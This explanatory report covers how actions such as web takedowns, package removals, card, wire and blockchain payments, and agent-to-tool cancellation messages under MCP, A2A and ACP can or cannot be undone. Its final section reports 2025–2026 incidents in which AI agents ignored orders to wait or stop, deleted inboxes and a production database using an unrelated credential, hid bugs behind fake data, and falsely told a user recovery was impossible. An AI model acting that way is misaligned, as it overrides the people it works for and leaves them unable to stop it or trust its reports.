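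After a takedown, the server returns an error when it receives a request for the old address. This ends new access at that address, but the publisher has to ask whoever holds other copies to remove them. Google lets a site's owner hide a page from its search results for about six months, and the page stays out after that only if it has been taken down or the owner blocks it from search. The Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages, considers removal requests but does not promise to grant them. A feed reader may keep an item it has already downloaded.

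Mastodon and other social networks that use the ActivityPub standard send a copy of each public post to the servers of the author's followers. When the author deletes a post, the author's server sends those servers a delete message. The standard recommends that they remove their copies but does not require it, and the author's server cannot check whether they have.

Taking a page down also removes the most obvious place for a correction. A reader who saw a wrong price on Monday and finds an error page on Tuesday may go on believing the price. Scientific journals generally deal with this by leaving a retracted paper online, clearly marked as retracted. That works for a factual mistake, but if the page disclosed somebody's medical history, leaving it up would continue the harm, so the publisher should remove it and contact those who hold copies.

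### Package registries

Removing published software can harm people who depend on it. Programmers' tools automatically download components, called packages, from public registries. In March 2016 Azer Koçulu, a programmer in a dispute over a package name, removed more than 250 of his packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript. One of them, left-pad, was 11 lines of code that added characters to the start of a piece of text. Many other projects depended on it, often without their developers knowing, and could not be built until npm restored it a few hours later.

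npm responded by restricting removal, and other registries have restrictions of their own.

| Registry | What the publisher can do |
|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | Remove a package within 72 hours if no other public package depends on it. After that, it must also have fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and a single owner |
| PyPI (Python) | Delete a release, or "yank" it so that tools skip it unless somebody asks for that exact version |
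| crates.io (Rust) | Yank a version, so that new projects cannot select it but projects already using it can still download it |
| Maven Central (Java) | Publish a new version. The registry does not normally change or remove old ones |

npm also never lets anybody reuse the number of a removed version. If it did, one programmer's version 1.2.0 might contain different code from another's, and neither would have any reason to suspect it.

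These rules protect people who rely on a package, but they also make it harder for a publisher to withdraw one released by mistake. Removing a package from the registry does not delete it from private mirrors or from computers that have already installed it. If a release contained a password, the password's owner has to change it even if the registry removes the release.

### Card payments

The available remedy for a card payment depends on the stage it has reached. First, the cardholder's bank approves the amount and sets it aside (authorisation). The merchant then claims the money (capture), sometimes immediately and sometimes only when it ships the goods. The banks move the money later (settlement).

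| Stage | Remedy | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised, not captured | Void: the merchant gives up its claim on the reserved money | Merchant, then the cardholder's bank |
| Captured | Usually a refund, though some processors allow a void until they send off the day's payments | Merchant |
| Settled | Refund | Merchant |
| Settled and disputed | Chargeback: the cardholder's bank takes the money back through the card network | Cardholder and both banks |

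A void comes closest to a true cancellation because no money has moved, though the bank may still take several days to release the reserved amount to the cardholder. An authorisation that the merchant never captures expires by itself, typically after about a week for an online purchase. The merchant can void a payment only until it is captured or, with some processors, until the processor submits the day's payments. After that, a void fails and the merchant has to make a refund.

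A refund is a second payment in the opposite direction, with its own costs and risks. Suppose a customer pays £100 and the merchant's payment processor charges 1.5% plus 20p, which is £1.70. If the merchant refunds the full £100 and the processor keeps its fee, as many do, the customer gets all their money back and the merchant loses £1.70. The customer can also lose money if exchange rates change. If somebody in Britain buys something for $100 when a dollar costs 80p, and gets $100 back when it costs 78p, they have paid £80 and received £78.

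The refund can also fail. The merchant's account may hold too little money, or the cardholder's bank may reject the refund because the cardholder's account has closed. If the reply to the refund request is lost, the outcome of the refund is unknown too.

A chargeback lets a cardholder dispute a payment that the merchant will not refund. The cardholder tells the bank that, for example, the payment was fraudulent or the goods never came, and the bank reclaims the money from the merchant's bank. Card networks commonly allow up to 120 days to file a claim, depending on the reason. The merchant can contest the claim with evidence and often pays a fee for the dispute. The networks allow chargebacks only for listed reasons, which do not normally include a change of mind.

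### Cancelling a wire transfer

A wire transfer is a chain of payment orders. The customer sends an order to a bank, which sends its own order to the next bank, and so on until the recipient's bank pays the recipient. In the United States, most business wire transfers are governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted. Under Article 4A, whether a sender can cancel an order depends on whether the bank that received it has accepted it. A bank in the middle of the chain accepts an order by sending its own order to the next bank. The recipient's bank can accept in several ways, including by paying the recipient.

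Before the bank accepts a payment order, the sender can cancel it without the bank's consent if the cancellation meets requirements for form and timing. The New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* allows a sender to cancel orally, electronically or in writing, but if the sender and the bank use a security procedure, the cancellation must be verified through it unless the bank agrees otherwise. An agent's stop button that sends the bank an unverified message may therefore have no legal effect. The bank must also have a reasonable opportunity to act on the cancellation before it accepts the order, so a message that arrives one second before acceptance will probably not count.

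Under the Illinois General Assembly's *810 ILCS 5/4A-211*, a payment order that a bank has accepted can be cancelled only if the bank agrees or the payment system's rules allow cancellation without its agreement. If the bank has already sent its own order to another bank, that order must be cancelled too. Once the recipient's bank has accepted, the law permits cancellation only if nobody authorised the payment or the sender made certain mistakes, such as paying twice, paying the wrong person or paying too much.

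An effective cancellation nullifies the acceptance, and nobody then has any right or obligation based on it. But the recipient may already have the money, or have spent it. According to the North Carolina General Assembly's *GS 25-4A-211*, the recipient's bank can recover it only as far as the law on mistake and restitution allows. Under the version in Justia's *2018 New Mexico Statutes* (2018), a sender who asks to cancel after acceptance may have to pay the bank's expenses, including reasonable attorney's fees, whether or not the cancellation succeeds.

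If no bank accepts an order, the law cancels it at the end of the fifth business day after its payment or execution date. Separately, US federal rules generally let consumers who send money abroad cancel within 30 minutes of paying, as long as the recipient has not yet collected the money or received it in an account. Some providers hold the transfer for those 30 minutes, much as Gmail holds an email.

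### Cancellation requests between banks

Banks ask one another to cancel payments by exchanging standard messages. ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages, includes a cancellation request called camt.056 and a reply called camt.029. A typical request goes through these steps:

1. The sender's bank issues a camt.056 with the reference of the original payment and a reason.
2. A bank that still holds the payment can stop it. A bank that has passed the payment on forwards the request.
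3. If the recipient has already been credited, the recipient's bank checks the account and usually asks the recipient for permission to take the money back.
4. The recipient's bank accepts or refuses the request, or reports that it is still looking into it.
5. If it accepts, it sends the money back in another message, a payment return.

Under the euro area's standard credit transfer scheme, the sender's bank has 10 banking business days to ask for the return of a duplicate payment or one made because of a technical fault, and 13 months in a case of fraud. The recipient's bank has 15 banking business days to answer. It refuses by sending a camt.029 message and accepts by returning the money. Grounds for refusal include a closed account, too little money in the account, and a recipient who objects or does not answer.

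The sender may therefore wait weeks to learn whether a cancellation request succeeded. An agent that reports "payment cancelled" when its bank sends the camt.056 is reporting too early, because the bank has only requested the cancellation. Even if the request is accepted, the recipient's bank can charge for returning the money.

### Instant payments and blockchain transfers

An ordinary bank transfer may wait in a queue for hours, so there may be time to cancel it. Instant payments remove most of that time. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer customers instant euro transfers, which must reach the recipient within ten seconds at any hour. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's FedNow service settles each payment individually, and settlement is final. The sending bank can ask for the money back, but the receiving bank does not have to return it.

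Under British law, a customer generally cannot withdraw an ordinary payment order once the bank has received it. This rule applies to the £4,800 payment in the earlier example. If the agent had used a wrong account number, the bank would have had to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. The bank has no such duty if the account number was right but the firm should never have paid the invoice, so the firm has to ask its supplier for a refund.

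The sender of a blockchain transfer has no bank to ask to cancel it. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, adding entries in blocks. After a Bitcoin user broadcasts a transaction, it waits until a miner (an operator who competes to add blocks) includes it in a block. While it waits, the sender can broadcast a second transaction that returns the same coins to the sender and offers a higher fee. Miners will usually prefer the second transaction, but they are not obliged to, and one may already have included the first.

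A Bitcoin payment never becomes strictly final, but each block added after it makes it harder to reverse. In 2008, Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, calculated that an attacker who is *z* blocks behind will eventually catch up with probability (*q*/*p*)ᶻ. Here *q* is the attacker's share of the network's computing power, *p* = 1 − *q* is the honest miners' share, and *q* is smaller than *p*. Nakamoto also allowed for blocks that the attacker might build secretly while the recipient waits. With *q* = 10%, the chance of reversing a payment is then about 20% after one block and 0.02% after six, which take roughly an hour. Reversing a payment this way requires attacking the network, so it doesn't help an honest sender who regrets one.

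The recipient can return the coins in a new transaction, with a new fee. If nobody holds the key to the receiving address, nobody can return them. In 2016 the operators of Ethereum, another blockchain, agreed to reverse the effects of a theft of more than $50 million. Some refused the change and continued the old ledger, which still runs as Ethereum Classic and on which the theft was never reversed.

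### When an AI agent does the buying

Protocols for purchases by AI agents run on top of these payment systems and have the same limits. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. In its first version, an agent can cancel a checkout until the purchase is complete. After that, the merchant's server returns an error if the agent tries to cancel. The merchant can report a refund in its order updates, but the agent has no command for obtaining one and has to use the merchant's ordinary returns process.

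Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from September 2025, deals with refunds mainly before the purchase. Its first version lets a user instruct an agent to buy only refundable items, and lets a merchant specify how many days the buyer has to claim a refund. It is sensible for the user to set the refundable-only limit before the purchase, while the agent can still choose another seller, but the refund depends on the merchant honouring its terms. Coinbase's x402, which lets a program pay for a web service with digital currency, typically moves the money on a blockchain, where the buyer has no chargeback and must rely on the seller to return it.

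Other criticism concerns evidence. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the company that runs the agent has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction. The retailer checked an access token, a piece of data showing that the user had given the agent access to the account. The user may have approved that access weeks earlier, and the new restriction never left the agent company's systems.

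Luitel proposes that the agent's company turn each instruction into a signed record of what the agent may do. The user would approve it, and the retailer would check it before taking the order. Every company involved would record the same reference number for the task. In the shirt example, the retailer's check would block the purchase, so nobody would need a refund. If a purchase did go wrong, the linked records would help settle who was responsible, though somebody would still have to send the money back.

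AP2 already supplies part of this by recording the limits that the user approved and the information each company received. According to Luitel, AP2 does not settle who bears the loss from an unwanted purchase, how long each company must keep its evidence, or how anyone can retrieve it later. Storage matters because a cardholder may dispute a purchase months later, when one of the companies may have deleted its part of the record.

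US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. Luitel objects that it would not expressly require evidence that connects the different companies' systems. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published a draft paper on agents' identity and permissions. The paper proposes a first project on agents working inside an organisation and leaves open whether a later one will cover consumers' agents that buy from outside shops.

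## 2024 to 2026: what a cancel message between agents and tools proves

An agent usually reaches a bank or a mail service through another program, which offers the service's functions to the agent as tools. When the user presses stop, the agent's software sends a cancellation request to that program. The protocol between the two programs determines what the reply proves.

### The Model Context Protocol

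Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way of connecting AI applications to tools. The client is the part of the agent's software that sends requests, and the server is the program that provides the tools. Paying an invoice through MCP takes five steps:

1. The model outputs a request to use the payment tool.
2. The client sends the request to the server under an ID, such as 123.
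3. The server calls the bank's payment service.
4. The bank changes its ledger and replies to the server.
5. The server sends the result to the client.

To cancel, the client sends the server a message containing the request's ID and, optionally, a reason. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that the server stop working on the request and not respond to it. The server may ignore the message if it does not recognise the ID, has already finished or cannot cancel the work. The message goes no further than the server, so if the bank has its own cancellation function, the server's programmer has to write the code that calls it.

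The server never acknowledges the message, an arrangement that the specification calls "fire and forget". A client that hears nothing after cancelling a payment could be in any of four situations:

- The message went astray, and the server is still working.
- The server stopped before it called the bank.
- The server stopped after it called the bank, and the bank is making the payment.
- The payment went through before the message arrived, and the response got lost on its way back.

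The specification also recommends that clients ignore any response that arrives after they cancel. This makes sense for a web search whose results are no longer needed, but a late response about a payment may be a receipt with the bank's reference number, so the client should keep it. Developers can do this because the recommendation isn't binding.

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) toolkit for the Ruby programming language gives a tool a token to check from time to time for cancellation, but does not forcibly stop the tool's code. If the tool returns a result after the toolkit has registered a cancellation, the toolkit discards the result on the server. A tool that never checks its token could therefore make a payment and return the bank's confirmation, and the client would receive nothing.

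### When a lost connection counts as a cancellation

In the July 2026 revision of MCP, a client that reaches its server over the web cancels a request by closing the connection on which it is waiting for the response. The server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation, so it can't tell a user who pressed stop from one who lost their connection. A client should also cancel a request that has taken too long, so the server may receive a cancellation for a slow payment that no person asked to cancel.

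The revision also removed the ability to resume a broken response. According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), if a response breaks off, the request is lost and the client must issue it again under a new request ID. This is risky for a payment, because the server cannot use the ID to match the second request to the first, and the bank may pay twice unless both requests carry the same idempotency key. After a stop order, the client should not reissue the request.

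### Tasks in the November 2025 version

*Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) explains that a Model Context Protocol (MCP) client normally waits for the server's response before it continues. That works for a quick database query but not for a job that takes an hour. In November 2025 the protocol's developers added an experimental feature called Tasks (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The server immediately returns a task ID, which the client uses to check progress. A task can be working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled, and the last three statuses are final.

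Tasks had a cancellation request of their own, and unlike the ordinary message it received a reply. The Model Context Protocol rules for it were as follows:

1. If the task already had a final status, the server had to reject the request.
2. Otherwise the server had to mark the task "cancelled" before replying, and should try to stop the work.
3. The task had to stay "cancelled" even if the work then ran to completion or failed.

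Suppose a firm's agent starts a task that pays 200 employees, and the user cancels after the 120th payment. The server marks the task "cancelled" and replies. If the payment program keeps running, it pays the other 80 employees, and the status still reads "cancelled". The client would see the same status if the program had stopped after 120 payments, or if the user had cancelled before the first.

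The third rule exists because a final status is more useful if it never changes. But the rule fixes the status when the server accepts the cancellation, which may be before the work ends. The specification also defined "cancelled" as cancelled before completion, so a programmer who read only the definition would wrongly conclude that cancelled work never completes.

In principle, the client could still find out what had happened by asking for the task's result, because the server had to return whatever the original request would have returned. However, the server could delete a cancelled task immediately. The specification advised clients to collect any information they needed before cancelling, but in the wages example the client needs to know what happened after it cancelled.

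### What changed in July 2026

The July 2026 revision moved Tasks out of the core protocol and into an optional extension with different rules.

| | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a call becomes a task | The client asks for it | The server, if the client supports the extension |
| Reply to a cancellation request | The task, already marked "cancelled" | An empty acknowledgement |
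| Status if the work finishes anyway | Stays "cancelled" | May become "completed", with the result attached |
| Status if the tool reports an error, such as a refused payment | "Failed" | "Completed", with the error in the result |
| Finding a task without its ID | The client can ask for a list, if the server offers one | No list |

The acknowledgement proves only that the server received the request. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specification, the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may remain "working", and it may never become "cancelled". This is more accurate than the November version, which required the server to mark the task "cancelled" at once. A payment that goes through despite the cancellation can now show up as "completed".

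A result that arrives after a cancellation may still fail to show up, depending on the server's software. According to *Tasks*, the Model Context Protocol's guide for users of its official C# toolkit, the toolkit first marks the task "cancelled" and then signals the tool to stop. It also requires the server's task records to ignore any change to a final status. The guide explains that this keeps a late cancellation from overwriting a result, but it also keeps a late result from overwriting a cancellation. If the bank confirms the payment a second after the toolkit has marked the task, the status stays "cancelled", much as it did under the November rules.

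The other statuses also don't establish whether the bank paid. A "completed" task may contain the bank's refusal. "Failed" indicates an error in the exchange of messages, which may have occurred after the bank paid, but a server may also mark a task "failed" because the task's lifetime has run out. While a task is "working", the bank may already have moved the money. The client can infer what happened to the payment only from a result that reports it, and that result is the server's account of what the bank did.

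The extension lets a client delete everything it holds about a task as soon as it has sent a cancellation request. This saves memory if the task was an unwanted report, but it is a mistake if the task was a payment, because there is no list of tasks and a client that has deleted the ID cannot find the task again. The specification recommends that clients store task IDs where they will survive a crash, and a client that makes payments should also keep them after a cancellation.

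### Agent2Agent and the Agent Client Protocol

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that one agent can use to delegate work to another. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. A firm's agent might use it to ask a bookkeeping agent at another company to pay an invoice.

The A2A rules resemble those of MCP's Tasks but give the server a clearer way to refuse. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a server that receives a cancellation request tries to cancel the task but does not guarantee success. It returns the task with its updated status, or an error if the task has finished or cannot be cancelled at its current stage. The client can tell from the error that the payment may have happened. It can also fetch the task's status later, or list its tasks if it has lost the ID.

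A2A deliberately keeps each agent's internal state and tools private, so a "canceled" task describes only the bookkeeping agent's own work. If that agent pays through an MCP server, the payment request may still be on its way to the bank, where the first agent can't see it. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for its A2A cancel function, says clients should expect no more updates on a task after cancelling it. If the payment goes through later, the client may have to check to find out.

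The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) connects code editors to programming agents. Its developers declared a general cancellation message stable on 29 June 2026 (Agent Client Protocol, 2026). The protocol makes support for the message optional and allows a program that supports it to decide not to cancel. Whether or not it cancels, that program must answer the original request with either a valid response, which may contain partial results, or an error code reserved for cancelled requests.

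ACP's cancellation message is more informative than MCP's ordinary one because the program must respond. Under Bukhonov's *Request Cancellation Mechanism*, the proposal behind the ACP message, a program that finishes before it processes the cancellation should send its normal response. The client can then distinguish work that finished from work that stopped early, but it can't tell from the error code what the program changed before it stopped.

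The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) also has a broader message that cancels everything the agent is doing in a session. The agent should then stop its requests to the language model and abort its tool calls. In version 2 of ACP, the agent next reports that it is idle and gives "cancelled" as the reason. The main work has stopped by then, but background work may keep sending updates, so an editor that displayed "stopped" might be wrong about the background work.

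### The case for cooperative cancellation

All three protocols let the receiver decide whether to stop, an approach programmers call cooperative cancellation. The designers had practical reasons. A message takes time to travel, so the work may be over when it arrives. Bukhonov points out that a program that does one thing at a time may be unable to react to a cancellation while it is busy. In the design proposal for the Tasks extension, the Model Context Protocol's developers add that the program receiving the request is often separate from the one doing the work. The first program can record the request immediately, but the second decides whether and when to act on it. The November version had required the first program to report a status it might not yet know.

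Forcing the work to stop could also leave a change half made, as with the orphaned calls of the 1980s. A cooperative program can reach a safe point and clean up before it stops.

These are good reasons not to promise that the work will stop, but weaker reasons not to report what happened. Anduril, a defence company, requires a report from agents in its own task system once they have been sent a task. According to Anduril's *CancelTask*, the system cancels a task at once if it has not yet sent it to an agent. Otherwise, the agent must either mark the task as cancelled or report that it cannot cancel it and explain why. NVIDIA's *Cancel a Task*, the documentation for one of the chip company's management tools, is less demanding. It tells clients to fetch the task again after cancelling, because the operation may still be ending.

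Such reports would require an MCP server to keep a record of every cancelled request until its outcome is known, whereas the July 2026 revision made it easier to run servers that keep no records between requests. The server may also be unable to determine the outcome if it has lost its own connection to the bank. But the present rules place the burden on users who need certainty. A user may pay the supplier again by another route after wrongly assuming that the first payment was stopped, or leave the supplier unpaid after wrongly assuming that it went through.

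### How to find out what happened

Since a cancel message cannot settle the matter, the agent's software has to check. It can prepare by creating an idempotency key for each action and saving it before the request leaves. After a stop order, it can then follow these steps:

1. **Stop new calls.** The software blocks every further tool call that could change anything, including automatic retries. Otherwise it may cause the very effect that it is trying to rule out.
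2. **Send the cancellation request and keep all records.** The request may arrive in time. The software keeps its keys, task IDs and logs, and saves any late response.
3. **Ask the system that holds the effect.** For a payment this is the bank. The question must be a read-only query, since a retry could make the payment.
4. **Match by idempotency key.** The amount and the payee are not enough, because a firm may owe the same supplier the same sum twice. If the bank cannot search by key, the software needs another unique reference that it sent with the payment and that appears in the bank's records.
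5. **Wait out the period in which a late request could still land.** If the bank finds no matching payment, the software asks again until that period has ended.
6. **Report "unknown" until the evidence settles it.** If the period has no known end, a person has to take the question to the bank.

The software should carry out the first step even when it cannot reach the bank, because that step doesn't depend on the rest. The software can also read from other systems in the meantime, since reading changes nothing.

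### When "not found" means "not yet"

If the bank finds the payment, it can settle the question immediately, but if it finds nothing, it may have been asked too early. The payment request could still be in the network, in the MCP server's queue or in the bank's queue. The bank may also have made the payment without its enquiry service showing it yet, because such services often read from a copy of the ledger that lags behind the original.

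The software can work out when "not found" becomes reliable if it knows three limits. Let *E* be the latest time at which the bank will accept the request, *P* the longest time the bank takes to process it, and *L* the longest delay before the result appears in the enquiry service. Then "not found" shows that no payment happened only if the software asks after

*T* = *E* + *P* + *L*.

The first limit matters most. If the request carries an expiry time and the bank enforces it, the bank will not carry out the request if it arrives after that time. If the request never expires, neither *E* nor *T* has a value, and "not found" never becomes proof, however long the sender waits. Some services offer a quicker solution by letting the sender void a key, after which they refuse any request that arrives with it.

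MCP's developers dealt with the same ambiguity when they designed Tasks. A client that asked about a new task and got "not found" could not have known whether the server had dropped the task or had not yet created it. The extension therefore requires a server to be able to find a task before it hands out the task's ID. If a client with a valid ID still gets "not found", the server may have deleted the task after it expired, or the setup may be faulty. The C# guide warns that if several copies of a server keep separate records, a copy that did not create a task will never find it.

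### Ranking the evidence

The software may collect several pieces of evidence about one payment, and they may conflict. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's statement that it cancelled the payment | What the model concluded from its context | Whether anything stopped |
| The client's record of sending a cancellation request | The request left the client | Whether the server received it |
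| The server's acknowledgement | The server received the request | Whether the server acted on it |
| A task status of "cancelled" or "failed" | How the server classified its own work | What the bank did |
| "Not found" from the bank before time *T* | The payment is not visible yet | Whether it will appear |
| A tool result that includes the bank's reference | The bank's reply, as the server passed it on | Whether the server reported it correctly and whether the payment is final |
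| "Not found" from the bank after time *T* | The bank did not pay, if the limits held | Whether the limits held and the search used the right key |
| The bank's final record, matched by key | Whether the bank paid | Whether the supplier will return the money |

The agent's own statement is the least reliable evidence because it isn't based on any new observation of what happened. If the context contains a cancellation request and nothing to the contrary, the model may well output that the payment has stopped. When two pieces of evidence disagree, the software should generally rely on the one from the party closest to the effect, so a bank record showing a completed payment outweighs a task marked "cancelled". Both records can be accurate, because they describe different systems.

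Emails and web pages may have no single final record. The best evidence of what happened to an email is usually the receiving server's acceptance, and records on the publisher's server can show only that its own copy of a page is down.

### The £4,800 payment after the stop order

In the example of the small firm, the agent submitted the payment at 10:00:03, the connection failed at 10:00:05 and the user pressed stop at 10:00:06. Suppose the agent had reached the bank through an MCP server over the web, and the connection had failed between the client and that server. The server would have treated the break as a cancellation, but the bank had already accepted the payment. Under the July 2026 rules, the client would then have issued the request again under a new ID, but the stop order prevents this.

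Suppose also that the bank rejects any payment request that arrives more than 30 seconds after it was made, takes at most 10 seconds to process one, and updates its enquiry service within another 20 seconds. Then *E* is 10:00:33 and *T* is 10:01:03.

| Time | Event | What the software can tell the user about the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:06 | The user presses stop. The software blocks new payments and retries | Unknown |
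| 10:00:07 | The bank credits the supplier | Unknown |
| 10:00:08 | The software asks the bank for a payment with the saved key. The enquiry service is behind the ledger and returns "not found" | Unknown. The bank shows no payment yet, and the software will keep checking until 10:01:03 |
| 10:00:28 | The software asks again. The bank returns a completed payment of £4,800 with the same key, credited at 10:00:07 | Paid. The stop order came too late |

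At 10:00:08 the software had a broken connection and a stop order, and the bank could find no payment. These signs suggested that the cancellation had worked, but the supplier already had the money. Twenty seconds later, one matching record showed that the payment had gone through, so the software had no reason to wait until 10:01:03.

If the bank had still returned "not found" at 10:01:03, the software could have told the user that no payment had gone out. If the bank had published no time limits, the software would have had to keep reporting "unknown" and give someone at the firm the key, the amount and the time of the request so they could ask the bank to trace it.

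## What agents did in 2025 and 2026 when people tried to stop or reverse them

In the invented example, the bank had a conclusive record of what happened to the £4,800. People in real incidents have often had less evidence. The four cases below involve three kinds of failure: an order that did not stop the agent, damage that someone could not repair in time, and a false account of events.

| Case | Stopping the agent | Restoring what it changed | Reporting what happened |
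|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database, July 2025 | An order to change nothing did not prevent the deletion | The owner got the data back | The agent wrongly reported that recovery was impossible |
| Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Two typed orders failed, and killing the processes worked | Probably possible for most messages | The agent's explanation conflicts with Yue's |
| Article about Scott Shambaugh, February 2026 | The operator left the agent running for six more days | Not possible once people had read it | The article contained invented details |
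| PocketOS database, April 2026 | The deletion took nine seconds | The hosting company recovered the data days later | Backups looked unavailable when copies still existed |

Most of the details come from accounts that the people affected published online. These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. People rarely write about an agent that stopped when they told it to, so it is unclear whether the four failures came from fifty stop orders, which would be alarming, or from a million, which would be a low rate. Some failures also go unnoticed. If the owner of the Replit database had believed the agent's report that his data was gone for good, he would have written about a lost database and never discovered that the report was false. Anthropic's estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions doesn't measure how often attempts to stop them fail, because it counts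 such actions whether or not anybody wanted to stop them.

### Typed orders and killed processes

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running OpenClaw on a Mac Mini. OpenClaw is free software that lets a language model operate a person's computer and accounts. According to Tom's Hardware, she asked the agent to suggest which messages in her inbox to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began clearing the inbox without waiting for her approval.

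Yue twice told the agent to stop, in different words, but it carried on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduced a post in which she wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The deletions ended when she killed all the agent's processes (its running programs) there.

The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes a message in which the agent said it had deleted or archived hundreds of Yue's emails, though some headlines said it had wiped her whole inbox. Archived emails stay in the mailbox, and many mail services keep trashed messages for a few weeks, so Yue could probably have restored most of them.

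The agent had worked well for weeks on Yue's smaller test inbox. She believes her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of the model's context with a summary. If the summary left out her instruction to wait, the model would have continued without it. The Daily Star presented this explanation as fact, but Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) more accurately attribute it to Yue.

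Compaction could explain why the agent started without permission. It explains less well why the agent did not stop, because the two stop orders were new messages. The software may have held them in a queue until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Killing the processes avoided both problems by shutting down the program that had access to the mailbox. But Yue had to be near the computer to do this, and it did not move back the emails that the agent had already moved.

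In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes a similar failure involving Cursor, a programming tool. He writes that after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. In December 2025 a member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to enforce such limits. Crane argues that instructions to a model are only advisory and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the limits. Yue's experience supports this, because her instruction to wait and her orders to stop were text for the model to process and did not remove its access to the mailbox.

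### A deletion that left no time to intervene

PocketOS makes software that rental firms, mostly car rental firms, use for bookings, payments and customer records. By Crane's account, an agent was doing a routine task in the firm's staging environment (a separate setup for testing) on Friday 24 April 2026 when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It looked for another and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database, and the command deleted the storage volume that held the live data.

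Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to realistically notice the command and stop it.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* distinguishes between the companies' products involved in the case, which short accounts tend to confuse. The agent ran in Cursor, made by Anysphere, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Railway provided the hosting.

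Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, replied to Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". However, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, shows that the system had worked as designed. When a customer deleted a volume through the website, Railway held the deletion for 48 hours in case they changed their mind. When a program such as an AI agent sent the same instruction through Railway's API, its interface for other software, Railway deleted the volume immediately, with no undo. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

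Crane and Railway give different reasons why the token could delete a database. Crane created it to add and remove web domains, and wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that already existed, such as one for a single project, but concedes that Railway's setup process made it easy to create one with full access. Both may be right, since a token limited to one project can still do more than manage domains.

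Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, and he had restored PocketOS's system from a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newer customers were missing from the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to fix.

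Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware covered Crane's announcement of this on 27 April. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case its equipment fails. Crane had suspected that Railway was slow to answer because the data was gone or the company couldn't recover it. Crane had also concluded that every recent backup was gone, partly because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

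The recovery restored the data, but it could not reverse Saturday's disruption, because the rental firms had already dealt with that day's customers as best they could. If the firms had also entered new bookings in the three-month-old version of the database, someone would have had to merge those with the recovered records.

Railway's article confirms the main facts of Crane's account, including the command, the token's full access and the lack of an undo. Crane is the main source for what the agent was doing beforehand.

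### A false report that recovery was impossible

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an events business and online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. TechTarget reports that the serious trouble began on 17 July, when Lemkin complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports. He then posted what appeared to be screenshots of messages in which the agent reported that it had deleted his production database, which held his live data, during a code freeze (a period when nobody is supposed to change anything).

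Lemkin gave his order before the deletion. Like Yue's instruction to wait, it was text given to the model, and apparently nothing in Replit's software enforced it.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. In an 18 July post that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that Replit had assured him its rollback function (which restores an earlier saved version) did not cover databases and that all versions of his database were destroyed. He added that this was wrong and the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data "manually", which presumably means he ran the rollback himself. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

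The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide correctly described a rollback as reverting everything after a chosen checkpoint, including database changes. The agent could have checked the guide or said that it did not know.

A false report that data is permanently lost can make the loss worse. A user who believes it might spend two days rebuilding a database by hand, then discover that a rollback would work. Because the rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, they would have to choose between the old data and the new work. A user who is told that it's unknown whether the data can be recovered has a reason to look for backups before changing anything else.

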